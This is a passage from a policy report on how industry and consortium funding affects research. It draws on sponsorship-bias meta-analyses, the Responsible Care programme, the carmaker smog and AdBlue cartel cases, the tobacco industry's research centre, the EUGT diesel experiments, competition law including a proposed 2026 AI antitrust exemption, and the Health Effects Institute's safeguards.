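Bo and colleagues suggest that non-profits could act as intermediaries, giving academics access to companies' resources and data while keeping commercial influence out of the research. MITRE already does something similar with carmakers' data in the PARTS partnership.

### Honest checkers and trusted checkers

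The designs that make checkers honest are only partly the same as those that make people believe them. A firewall, like the Gujarat reform, keeps companies away from the people doing the measuring. It raised trust, but by less than the industry partner lowered it, so even a lab that does everything right could struggle to convince the public.

A lab could also win trust without becoming more accurate. Adding an advocacy group raised fairness ratings, but these experiments didn't test whether it improved the research. Auditors in Gujarat misreported more than a quarter of readings despite the state's old, reassuring-sounding limits on how long a firm could audit the same plant.

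If people trust a lab with one safeguard as much as a lab with three, a lab that cares mainly about its reputation has little reason to adopt more than the cheapest one. This weakens the forum-shopping model's prediction that companies will choose stricter hosts when the public is harder to convince, since lay people may not reward the extra strictness.

People who know how the checks work may respond differently. The Gujarat regulator approved the reform in advance and had staff on the study team, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a brief from 3ie, a non-profit that helped pay for the study. The regulator also sent each affected plant a letter explaining the new rules. The dirtiest plants then spent money on cutting pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to take the new reports seriously. A lab might therefore gain more credibility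 by letting regulators and critics help design its checks than by describing its safeguards to the public, though no experiment here compared the two.

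## Statistical comparisons of research and conduct by source of funding

Companies choose which researchers to fund, so industry-funded studies may differ from other studies in many ways besides funding. Statistical comparisons therefore can't isolate the effect of a funder as cleanly as the Gujarat experiment isolated the effect of new audit rules. But they cover thousands of real studies and factories, whereas the experiments on trust used invented trials and partnerships.

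### Results in drug and device research

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If half of the independent studies of a drug found that it worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51), although the reviewers rated that evidence as low quality.

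The review found very little evidence on side effects, which matter most for a safety lab. Only four papers had usable data, and the confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsored studies might report favourable results on harm much more often than other studies, or less often.

Weaker methods don't seem to explain why sponsored studies get different results from other studies. Lundh and colleagues found no difference between the two groups in randomisation, follow-up or selective reporting, and sponsored studies did better at keeping participants and researchers unaware of who got which treatment. The reviewers conclude that the standard checklists don't detect some industry bias.

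A checklist could miss a trial's choice of comparison. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a 2006 overview of clinical trials in which most industry-funded trials compared a company's drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs, or a different dose of the same drug. Even a perfectly run trial of this kind doesn't show whether a rival's drug is better. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their own results less often than the conclusions of other studies did (risk ratio 0.83, confidence interval 0.70 to 0.98).

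Part of the gap could also arise without bias if companies pay mainly for trials of drugs they already expect to work. The review can't separate this effect from industrial selection or from companies leaving bad results unpublished.

The effect may be smaller in other fields. *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research* cites an analysis by Rao in which industry-funded studies reported 3.2% more positive findings than other nutrition studies. Research on grains accounted for most of the difference.

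The drug figures are hard to apply to a consortium-funded lab because they mostly concern manufacturers' studies of their own products. Companies in a consortium have little reason to help exaggerate a rival's success, but they all gain if research finds that a product they all sell is harmless. Studies of mobile phones are therefore a closer comparison.

### Mobile phones and mixed funding

Huss, Egger and colleagues (2006), in *Source of Funding and Results of Studies of Health Effects*, reviewed 59 experiments in which researchers exposed volunteers to the kind of radiation that phones emit. The researchers then measured things like brain activity, hormone levels and performance on cognitive tests. Huss and colleagues checked whether each paper reported at least one statistically significant effect. Unusually, they put studies with mixed funding in a group of their own:

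| Source of funding | Studies | Reported a significant effect | Odds ratio compared with public or charity funding (95% interval) | Blinded both volunteers and assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry only | 12 | 33% | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.78) | 8% |
| Public or charity | 11 | 82% | 1 | 27% |
| Mixed | 14 | 71% | 0.56 (0.08 to 3.80) | 57% |
| Not reported | 22 | 77% | 0.76 (0.12 to 4.70) | 14% |

The mixed group's results look much more like those of the publicly funded studies than those of the industry-only studies, and the mixed group scored highest on all four of the review's quality measures. This is encouraging for labs that combine company and public money, and better than expected from Holman and Bruner's model, in which a public funder can make things worse.

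But the mixed group has only 14 studies, and its interval runs from 0.08 to 3.80, so these studies could be far less likely than publicly funded ones to report an effect, or several times more likely. Comparing the mixed group directly with the industry-only group, using the counts in the review, gives an odds ratio of 5 with an interval of roughly 0.9 to 27, so that difference could also be due to chance. If two of the mixed studies had come out the other way, the group's share would have dropped from 71% to 57%.

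The experiments also differed by funding source. The typical industry-only study came out in 1998, four years before the typical public or mixed one, and exposed volunteers for 180 minutes, compared with 20 minutes in public studies and 45 in mixed ones. None of the industry-only studies tested cognitive function, while eight of the 14 mixed studies did. Five industry-only studies measured hormones, which no public or mixed study did. The results may therefore have differed partly because the studies addressed different questions. When Huss and colleagues adjusted for design, quality and other factors, the industry odds ratio stayed between 0.04 and 0.14, but with so few studies they could adjust for only one factor at a time.

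Papers that report an effect can also be wrong. Publicly funded papers tested a median of ten outcomes, and a paper that tests ten independent outcomes has about a 40% chance of at least one significant result even if the radiation does nothing. Huss and colleagues say they don't know which kind of funding gives the most accurate results. They point out that public funders might favour researchers who expect to find harm.

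In this review, "mixed" means only that some money came from industry and some from elsewhere, so a mixed study's industry money could have come from a single company. INTERPHONE, an international study of phone use and cancer, comes closer to consortium funding. According to the funding statement in *Occupational exposure to radiofrequency electromagnetic fields and brain tumor risk*, two phone-industry bodies gave money to the Union for International Cancer Control, which passed it on to the researchers under agreements that guaranteed their scientific independence. A European research programme also provided funding. Someone sorting studies by funder name could easily classify INTERPHONE as publicly or charity funded.

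### Which questions companies pay for

The agenda-setting test compares research topics instead of results. Fabbri and colleagues reviewed 36 articles on corporate influence over research agendas in different fields. According to Fabbri's employer, the University of Sydney (2018), 19 of them showed that industry tends to favour research on products, processes or activities that it can sell. This count doesn't show how far companies shift an agenda, and the other 17 articles did not necessarily find the opposite.

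*The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports another study by Fabbri and colleagues, in which 40% of the projects sponsored by food companies looked at lack of physical activity as a cause of poor health and 10% looked at highly processed food. That split would suit a snack company, but showing that the companies caused it would require the corresponding percentages for projects they didn't fund.

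*Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda* (2017) compared the topics of industry-funded cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time, with those of other cohort studies and found no significant difference. Few of the studies disclosed food-industry funding, so the analysis could easily have missed a real difference.

Evidence on partnerships between universities and companies is also mixed. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* cites some studies in which company ties skewed academic agendas and others in which they didn't. It adds that many of these studies relied on surveys or interviews, and researchers may not notice what influences their choice of topic. If industrial selection is at work, company ties may not have changed any individual researcher's choices.

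### Company money in computing

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, studied 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. They identified funders from the papers' acknowledgements. About 10% of the papers had company funding, 51% had only public or non-profit funding, and the rest named no funder. Some authors forget to name a funder or choose not to, so the share with company funding is probably higher than 10%.

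Company-funded papers concentrated their citations slightly more, with 77% going to the ten fields they cited most, compared with 75% for publicly funded papers and 72% for papers with no funder. Gnewuch and Ruas interpret this as a sign of narrower interests, but the two-point gap between company-funded and publicly funded papers is small, and the fields a paper cites only roughly indicate its research question.

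The difference in citations is larger. The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, the median publicly funded paper 44, and the median paper with no funder 10. Companies may fund researchers who were already well known, and the papers they fund often introduce software or data that others have to cite.

Gnewuch and Ruas also report that 12% of company-funded papers have high citation impact, compared with 4% of publicly funded ones, but their method exaggerates the gap. They divided each group's h-index (the largest number h for which h papers have at least h citations each) by its number of papers. The h-index grows more slowly than the number of papers, so this lowers the score of the publicly funded group, which was five times as big. If the h-index grows roughly with the square root of group size, a publicly funded group the same size as the company-funded one would score about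 8%.

Companies also pay for the conferences themselves. Wang (2026), in *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences*, counted 19,124 sponsorships by 3,474 companies at 168 of 172 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024. Fewer than a fifth of the companies accounted for 80% of the sponsorships. Sponsorship of machine learning and computer vision conferences grew greatly after 2015. The number of sponsors per theory conference did not rise, and fewer distinct companies sponsored theory conferences.

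Wang mentions the worry that sponsors could shape research agendas but does not test whether sponsorship changed what anyone presented. The study is good evidence of what interests companies, but not that they influence research, since they may simply go where they can recruit.

The best evidence on topics in this group comes from social media research. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) checked 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for authors who had recently received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, worked for one of them, or collaborated with their employees. They found such a tie in 49% of papers (interval 43% to 55%), but a reader could have identified one from the paper itself in only 20%. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie that the journals'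 rules would cover.

The definition of a tie was broad. Past collaboration was the most common kind, and a paper counted as tied if even one author had a tie, although only 21% of the authors did. But the public data missed a lot of funding. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked the CVs of academics who had edited the papers, public records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded those academics.

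Grouping the papers by the sources they cite produced five topics. In three of them (mental health, political behaviour and social network analysis), the share of papers with industry ties was about what one would expect if ties were unrelated to topic. Ties were more common than expected in research on how people share misinformation, and much rarer in research on how platforms behave. A company would presumably prefer research on its users' mistakes to research on its own design, so this pattern fits the suspicion that industry ties skew the research agenda. But the pattern doesn't show whether companies drew researchers towards studying how people share misinformation or funded people who already did.

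Industry support was also concentrated among a few authors. The top 10% accounted for 79% of the total, counted as the years in which each company funded or worked with each author. Papers with industry ties got about twice as much attention as other papers, including from policy makers. If companies favour certain topics, policy makers could get a lopsided view of the evidence even if every paper they read is sound.

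In a 2025 essay on technology research, the same group suggests that companies also benefit from choices of method. The essay is an argument and does not measure how often these practices occur. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point to a Meta study that accepted a looser threshold than usual (p < 0.1) when it reported benefits for users' well-being. Research with Meta on the 2020 US election applied a stricter rule to possible harms. Leaving the platform appeared to reduce votes for Donald Trump by 2.6% (p = 0.015), but correcting for the number of outcomes tested raised the p-value to 0.076, which the researchers treated as not significant.

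The contrast is striking, but a correction of this kind is good practice when a study tests many outcomes. Two examples chosen by critics can't show that Meta picks its thresholds to suit itself. Showing that would require comparing thresholds across all of the company's published research.

### What joining Responsible Care changed

A convener ultimately wants companies to behave more safely, but research on the chemical industry shows that joining a programme can do little to change their behaviour. The US chemical industry's trade association set up Responsible Care in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Member companies had to adopt the programme's codes, which contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for cutting pollution. Companies assessed their own progress each year, with no requirement for outside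 verification, and by the late 1990s the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tracked 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's reported emissions by toxicity and compared them with the level expected for its size and type of production. Firms in the industry's self-regulation program started out dirtier than others and, from 1990, improved more slowly. The difference in improvement was 0.045 standard deviations a year, and the standard error implies an interval of about 0.018 to 0.072.

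The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half during this period. After 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points at firms outside the Responsible Care programme and by about 2 points at firms in it. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped most at companies that didn't join, perhaps by drawing critics' attention to them.

The main difficulty is that companies chose whether to join. Firms with plants that were hard to clean up might have joined for the protection of the programme's name, and their slow progress would make the programme look worse than it was. When King and Lenox compared each firm before and after it joined or left, the difference was no longer significant. However, few firms joined or left, so that test was weak.

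Gamper-Rabindran and Finger dealt with self-selection more directly in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, using data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. If a company joins the programme because of local pressure on its New Jersey plant, its Louisiana plant joins too, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger therefore used the characteristics of a firm's other plants to predict whether each plant would be in the programme, then checked whether plants that joined for such outside reasons became cleaner.

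The programme had no statistically significant overall effect on toxic air pollution per employee, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. The difference between participating and other plants was several times larger before correction for which firms joined, so much of the gap seems to come from that selection. The programme significantly reduced pollution at only about 1% of participating plants.

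The method assumes that a firm doesn't transfer cleaner techniques between its plants, which fits poorly with a programme meant to spread good practice. Statistical tests found no evidence against this assumption, but they can't prove it. Both studies measured pollution, not accidents, so they could have missed improvements in plant safety due to Responsible Care.

The industry later tightened the programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to Lenox's criticism by saying that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a mandatory security programme now included third-party verification. Chemical Processing, a trade magazine, later praised the programme's compulsory compliance and auditing. Neither article reports whether pollution or accidents fell as a result. The data in both statistical studies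 end before outside certification began in 2002.

Certification might have helped, but much would depend on who chose and paid the certifier, as it did with the pollution auditors in Gujarat.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a self-regulatory organisation for US nuclear plants that Joseph Rees studied and considers highly successful. The nuclear industry had fewer companies and less competition, and a government regulator could step in. The institute twice passed its assessment of a plant to that regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can find poor performers and impose penalties. A university lab acting as a convener could supply information about poor performers but would have to rely on someone else to impose penalties.

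### The missing category

None of these comparisons treats a group of competing companies as a separate kind of funder. Lundh and colleagues divided studies into industry-sponsored and other. Huss and colleagues used four categories, but none for joint funding by several companies. Gnewuch and Ruas recorded whether a paper had company money. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recorded whether authors had a tie to any of four companies and found that 7% had ties to more than one, but a researcher with separate grants from Meta and Google has a different arrangement from a lab whose member companies pay into a common pool and vote on projects. Barnes and Bero (1996) did study the output of one jointly funded body, the tobacco industry's Center for Indoor Air Research, whose history is known mainly from court cases and disclosed documents.

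The funding effect could therefore be smaller or larger in consortium-funded research than in research paid for by one company. To find out which, researchers would have to record how many companies paid, whether the companies competed with each other, whether they chose the projects and whether public money was involved. Researchers would also have to separate findings about one member's product from findings about something all the members sell.

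The comparison would need far more studies than Huss and colleagues had. Suppose 50% of independent studies and 64% of consortium-funded studies favour industry, a funding effect as large as in drug research. A researcher would need a little over 200 studies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Detecting a difference between consortium funding and single-company funding would probably take more, since both may make studies more likely to favour industry.

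## What court cases and disclosed documents show about joint industry research

The most direct evidence about research funded by groups of competitors comes from four cases in which a court, a regulator or a journalist obtained evidence of what member companies did in private. Two involve talks between carmakers about cleaning exhaust, and two involve research bodies that companies set up to study the health effects of their own products. None was a university lab, although both research bodies paid university scientists.

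These cases are useful for showing how joint research can fail and which rules might have prevented the failures. They can't show how often it fails, because prosecutors rarely investigate a programme that works. Even if 95% of joint programmes were honest, court records would consist almost entirely of the other 5%. Some bad programmes also stay hidden.

### US carmakers and smog

In the early 1950s Arie Haagen-Smit, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology, found that sunlight turns petrol vapour and nitrogen oxides into smog. US carmakers had denied that cars contributed to air pollution. Once other scientists accepted the finding, the companies handed the problem to their trade association, the Automobile Manufacturers Association, whose members made 99% of US cars, trucks and buses. The companies said cooperating would be faster. In an April 1955 speech, a Chrysler vice president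 said that when the public interest was at stake, companies could sometimes solve a problem sooner by sharing knowledge than by competing.

That July the companies agreed to exchange technical data on pollution controls and to use each other's patents for free. If one company licensed an outside inventor's patent, the others could use it at the same royalty. They also agreed not to publish development data or offer a device to the public unless all consented, according to *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (Real 1973), a federal judge's ruling on later lawsuits.

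Much of the evidence of what the companies said in private comes from a confidential Justice Department memorandum that a congressman published in the Congressional Record (1971). Minutes from April 1955 record the engineering committee's view that no company should gain a competitive advantage by solving the problem. A Du Pont employee who visited Detroit in 1960 reported that carmakers would try to avoid fitting exhaust reactors, which added cost without giving customers a better car. According to an internal association memo from January 1965, the industry did not want to start any voluntary programme to fit exhaust controls nationwide.

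A carmaker could have gained by developing smog controls first, even though they look like a natural subject for precompetitive research because nobody expected to win customers with them. If California had required a device that only one carmaker owned, its rivals would have had to pay royalties or catch up quickly. Under the agreement, no company could gain much by moving first or lose much by moving slowly.

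Outside inventors also had less to gain. The association's patent manager told a grand jury that an inventor who accepted a royalty of 10 cents from one carmaker couldn't charge the others more, although he thought the extra sales would make up for it. Outside competition seemed to make the carmakers move faster. They had said they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 model year, but after California certified devices from other companies, they announced that they could have controls ready for 1966.

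The memorandum recommended criminal charges, but the grand jury sat for 18 months without returning an indictment. In January 1969 the Justice Department brought a civil suit instead. According to Time's *Cooperation or Conspiracy*, the department accused the industry of "hindering and delaying" pollution controls as far back as 1953. The two sides settled after eight months of negotiation, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970). Several states and cities wanted the settlement to include an admission of liability, which would have helped them sue for damages, but the companies refused to settle on those terms.

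As a result, the government's evidence never went to trial. In 1973 Judge Real dismissed 34 follow-on suits, most of them from states and cities that wanted the companies to fit emission controls to cars already on the road. He ruled that competition law was the wrong tool for dealing with smog. He called the joint effort "less than spectacular", but the plaintiffs had conceded that their case did not depend on proving any specific delay in development.

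The memorandum gives only the prosecutors' side, with quotations chosen to support an indictment. It is strong evidence that the members saw little reason to fit controls and did not want anyone to get ahead, but weaker evidence of how long they delayed the controls.

The 1969 settlement, a consent decree, barred the companies from sharing confidential emissions technology and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators. In 1981 the Justice Department and the companies tried to let these terms lapse. A judge stopped them because they had skipped the public procedure the law requires (Curtis, 1981, *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc.*).

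The *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California then loosened the rules for a final five years. Carmakers could do lawful joint research and send joint statements to regulators, but they could not agree to delay installing a device or to stop each other from writing to regulators separately. They also had to send the Justice Department a copy of any agreement with another manufacturer restricting publicity about research. A consortium-funded lab could put similar terms in its membership contract, so that every member stays free to adopt a safety measure early and to disagree publicly with the others.

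### German carmakers and exhaust cleaning

From 2009 to 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group coordinated parts of a system that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. The system sprays a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust from an extra tank that needs refilling. With a bigger tank, the car can use more AdBlue to clean its exhaust more thoroughly, or go further between refills.

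The companies discussed the system at technical meetings known as the "circles of five", which covered a lot of legitimate engineering. But they also agreed on AdBlue tank sizes and how far a car should go between refills, and they exchanged assumptions about average AdBlue use. Each company could therefore be more confident that its rivals would not clean exhaust much better than the law required. According to DieselNet, the European Commission said this "removed the uncertainty about their future market conduct".

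In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875,189,000 for colluding on emissions cleaning (EUbusiness, *EU fines Daimler, VW EUR 875m for colluding on emissions cleaning*, 2021). Daimler revealed the cartel to the Commission and escaped a fine. DieselNet describes the decision as the first EU cartel decision based only on restricting technical development, with no price fixing or market sharing.

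The case was broader in 2019, when the Commission also accused the companies of limiting the roll-out of particle filters for petrol cars, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory*. In *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* (2021), BMW Group stressed that the Commission had dropped most of the charges and said the talks had no influence on its products. BMW had nevertheless acknowledged its part in the cartel as a condition of settling. The Commission treated the talks as capable by nature of restricting competition, so its decision doesn't establish how much dirtier the talks made the cars.

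On the day of the decision, the Commission's competition staff also wrote to the companies about eight other kinds of cooperation that they saw no reason to investigate further. The letter, European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), gives the staff's views and is not a formal ruling, but it is unusually specific about where the line falls:

| What the carmakers did together | Staff's position | Main reason |
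|---|---|---|
| Agreed on AdBlue tank sizes and refill ranges | Illegal | Could discourage cleaning beyond the legal requirement |
| Exchanged assumptions about average AdBlue use | Illegal | Same |
| Standardised the AdBlue filler neck | No further investigation | Drivers could use any bottle or pump |
| Wrote minimum quality requirements for parts | No further investigation | Each company could demand more |
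| Developed dosing software | No further investigation | Each company set it up separately for its own models |
| Focused joint work on liquid systems | No further investigation | Each company could still develop alternatives |
| Discussed a refill network | No further investigation | Acceptable if they shared demand data only in anonymous, combined form |
| Prepared a common position on future laws | No further investigation | Acceptable if they did not use it to coordinate their market conduct |

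The other two items were quality standards for AdBlue and warnings that tell drivers to refill.

The distinction is helpful for safety work. Rivals can usually agree on a minimum standard, but they risk breaking the law if they agree, even tacitly, not to exceed it. For example, a lab could help carmakers write a minimum test for driver assistance, but it should not let them compare how far each plans to exceed it. The condition about anonymous, combined data also fits how the PARTS partnership handles carmakers' crash records.

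### The tobacco companies' Center for Indoor Air Research

Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard founded the Center for Indoor Air Research in 1988, as evidence grew that second-hand smoke causes disease. Its stated purpose was to sponsor high-quality research on indoor air in general. Outside scientists reviewed some project proposals, while others, known as special-reviewed projects, went directly to a board of tobacco company executives for approval.

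In their 1996 study, Barnes and Bero found that the special-reviewed projects were more likely than the peer-reviewed ones to be about second-hand smoke and to support the industry's position. The industry also used them more often to argue against restrictions on smoking in public places. Barnes and Bero suggested that the companies funded the special-reviewed projects to get evidence for legal and political disputes, and funded the peer-reviewed projects to gain credibility and draw attention to other indoor pollutants.

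The two groups studied different subjects, so the difference in their results is hard to interpret. A study of carpet fumes, for example, has little chance of supporting or contradicting the industry's position on smoke. The suggestion about motives is also inferred from the pattern of funding. But the comparison shows a weakness in judging a research programme by its general procedures, because the centre had real peer review but could bypass it for the projects that mattered most to its members. University programmes that sell customised research to their largest members alongside ordinary projects should therefore expect outsiders to check both.

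In 1998 the tobacco companies reached a settlement with 46 US states that required them to close the centre and put millions of pages of internal documents online. In 2006 federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had conspired to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking and second-hand smoke.

### EUGT and the rigged Beetle

In 2007, Volkswagen, Daimler, BMW and the parts maker Bosch founded EUGT, a research group on transport and health. It commissioned studies from universities and institutes, and academic scientists sat on its advisory board. EUGT relied on company money, unlike the Health Effects Institute, which gets half its core funding from the US government.

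One of its projects was meant to show that modern diesel cars were much cleaner than old ones. In 2014 the Lovelace Respiratory Research Institute in New Mexico exposed ten monkeys to diluted exhaust from a diesel Volkswagen Beetle and from an older Ford pickup. The Lovelace researchers did not know that the Beetle contained the software Volkswagen used to cheat emissions tests, which made the car pollute less in the laboratory than on the road. The New York Times revealed the experiment in January 2018, using documents from a lawsuit against Volkswagen.

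EUGT also supported a study at RWTH Aachen University in which 25 healthy volunteers breathed low concentrations of nitrogen dioxide, a gas found in diesel exhaust, for a few hours. The university said that its ethics committee had approved the study, which concerned workplace exposure and was unrelated to the diesel scandal. The press often reported this study together with the monkey experiment, but the two had different problems. The monkey experiment relied on a car built to give a false result, whereas the Aachen researchers controlled the gas their volunteers breathed.

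The carmakers had already dissolved EUGT in 2017. After the revelations they condemned the experiments, and Volkswagen suspended its chief lobbyist.

The researchers in the monkey experiment would have needed to measure the car's emissions on the road to detect the rigging, as independent researchers did when they uncovered Volkswagen's cheating. A firewall would not have helped, because the exhaust would still have come from a rigged car. Buying a car from an ordinary dealer would not have helped either, because Volkswagen sold cars with the same software to the public. Labs that rely on members for data or products face the same risk and need some way to check what they receive.

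### What competition law protects

Worries about competition law can discourage companies from doing joint research. The US National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 reduces the legal risk. Courts must weigh the benefits of a joint research venture against its harm to competition, and cannot treat it as automatically illegal. If the members notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing, anyone who sues them successfully can normally recover only the actual damages, not counting legal fees, instead of the usual three times that amount.

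Congress extended the law to joint production in 1993 and to standards bodies in 2004. The 2004 extension covers a standards body only if it meets the legal definition of a standards organisation, and it does not cover the companies on the body's committees.

The law doesn't stop the government from suing. It doesn't cover exchanges of information on prices, costs or sales that the research does not reasonably require. It also excludes most agreements that restrict members' separate research or the marketing of their products. If the law had existed in 1955, it would probably have protected the smog agreement's exchange of technical data, but not the promise to keep finished devices off the market until everyone agreed.

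EU law takes a similar approach. Article 101 of the EU treaty bans agreements that restrict competition, but exempts those whose benefits reach consumers if they restrict competition no more than necessary and don't eliminate it. Separate rules automatically exempt many joint research agreements. In its 2021 letter, the Commission referred carmakers to the 2010 version of those rules, which it replaced in 2023.

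Neither system exempts an agreement just because its purpose is safety. Publishing a study of crash risks should cause few legal problems, but members take a greater risk if they use the lab's meetings to discuss when each will launch a product or adopt a safeguard.

### A proposed exemption for AI companies

In July 2026, Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Adam Schiff proposed a broader exemption for AI. The Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) described the bill as a narrow safe harbour that would let AI companies share information about threats and coordinate defences. The senators emphasised Chinese theft of US technology.

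The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would allow companies to share information and to agree to delay or limit the release, development, training or testing of AI. To use the exemption for such agreements, they would first have to tell the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division which risk they were addressing and what they planned to restrict.

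Both exemptions cover only certain security risks:

- foreign adversaries stealing AI or using it in ways that threaten national security
- AI that substantially helps someone build chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- AI that people can no longer adequately monitor, control or shut down
- AI that improves itself, or other AI, in ways that could cause any of these harms
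- weak security that could lead to them or benefit a foreign adversary

A lab studying whether chatbots harm children's mental health would not normally qualify, even if all the companies involved wanted to share their data. But the bill appears to cover universities that take part in qualifying work, because it applies to any "non-Federal entity".

Companies would still face some legal risk. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. The exemption for sharing information expressly excludes price fixing, dividing markets and boycotts. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop an arrangement likely to increase the overall security risk.

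An agreement to delay a dangerous AI model differs from the alleged agreement to delay smog controls, because the carmakers were accused of holding back the safety measure itself. But the distinction could be hard to apply. A new AI system might improve defences against cyberattacks and also help attackers, and companies that are behind would have a commercial reason to stress the danger. Unlike the exemption for sharing information, the exemption for delays has no list of exclusions, so much would depend on how strictly courts interpreted the companies' purpose.

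The bill has not become law. PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th) Congressional Activities* (2026) lists the Senate version as with the Judiciary Committee. House members introduced a companion bill on 23 July, the same day as the Senate version. In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year.

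If the bill passed, it could make cooperation easier for a university convener or for the standards body that some people plan to set up for frontier AI. But it would also keep companies' notices to the Justice Department secret and exempt them from freedom of information requests. The public learned the contents of the smog memorandum only through a leak. The bill would not stop companies from publishing their own notices, so a university could require this before agreeing to host the talks.

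## Case record in motor vehicles: three ways to fund research on one industry

Court records mostly cover joint research that went wrong. Three long-running programmes on motor vehicles give a less one-sided picture, and they differ mainly in who pays. The US government and vehicle makers share the core costs of the Health Effects Institute (HEI), which studies air pollution. Member companies pay for the Advanced Vehicle Technology (AVT) Consortium at MIT, which studies how people drive with assistance systems. Car insurers pay for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which tests vehicles and publishes ratings.

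Only AVT is a consortium-funded lab. HEI is a non-profit that gives grants to university researchers, and IIHS is a non-profit with its own research staff.

### Half government, half industry

In 1977 Congress required vehicle makers to test the health effects of their emissions. The companies and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) were already on bad terms, and each produced research to defend its own position, according to *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, a 2022 talk by Greenbaum, then president of the Health Effects Institute (HEI). The head of EPA and the companies' chief executives decided to pay for research together, and HEI opened in 1980.

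Greenbaum (2012), in *Testimony of Daniel S. Greenbaum*, described the safeguards to Congress, and HEI Energy, a newer programme that copies them, sets them out step by step:

1. Every five years HEI writes a research plan after consulting EPA, the companies and other interested groups.
2. A Research Committee of outside scientists turns a priority into an open competition. Independent experts assess the applications, the committee picks the winners, and HEI's board checks the selection process.
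3. The Research Committee supervises the work. Researchers can publish in journals, but they must also give HEI a full report of their findings, including analyses that found no effect.
4. A separate Review Committee, which had no part in choosing or supervising the study, examines the report. At least two biostatisticians take part, and HEI has a contractual right to the underlying data.
5. HEI publishes the report free of charge with the Review Committee's commentary.

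The sponsors have a say only in the first step, so HEI has a firewall in the full sense. It also has two parts of the Gujarat audit reform that most consortium-funded labs lack: the companies don't choose who does the research, and a second group can check the work against the original data.

The sponsors keep some influence over HEI. EPA's administrator and the main industry sponsors must both agree to the members of the board, which then appoints the committees without consulting them. Neither side can fill the board with its allies, but each could presumably block a candidate it considers hostile. The research plan and the funding are also renewed together every five years. Greenbaum calls this a chance to refocus the research, but it must also be when sponsors have the most leverage over what HEI studies.

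GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reviewed HEI early on and reported in *Air Quality Standards* (1986) that officials at EPA and at the companies considered its research credible, objective and of high quality. This agreement between former opponents is some evidence of the research's credibility, but both were paying for the work, and GAO's finding doesn't establish what outsiders thought of it.

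HEI was slower to produce results. Six years after its founding, it had completed four of its 49 projects, although GAO expected reports on 28 more by late 1986. EPA rated at least 44% of the research as highly relevant to current policy questions, so it may have found more than half less useful. GAO suggested more open dialogue between HEI and EPA to increase the number of relevant projects. That would help, but a firewall may make some loss of relevance unavoidable.

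### The reanalysis of two disputed studies

HEI's best-known project began with research by other groups. The Harvard Six Cities Study followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one. A larger study by the American Cancer Society (ACS) followed 552,138 adults from 1982 to 1989 and found a 17% difference. Both linked the higher death rates to fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across.

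In 1997 EPA relied on the two studies when it set new limits on fine particles. Industry groups and members of Congress questioned the results, and some critics demanded the raw data. Others objected that participants had been promised confidentiality. Harvard and the ACS asked HEI to arrange an independent reanalysis and agreed to open their data to the team HEI selected.

The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) describes how an expert panel held a competition and chose a team led by Daniel Krewski at the University of Ottawa. An advisory board that included interested parties suggested questions for the team to investigate, so critics could propose other explanations for the deaths without running the tests themselves. A separate group of reviewers then checked the results.

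Krewski's team first checked a sample of the original records and repeated the calculations. It found a few errors that made no material difference. The recalculated gap in death rates was 28% instead of 26% for Six Cities, and 18% instead of 17% for the ACS study.

The team then tried to make the result go away. Adding factors that the original researchers had recorded but not used, such as physical activity, lung function and marital status, changed little. Other tests weakened the link between particles and deaths:

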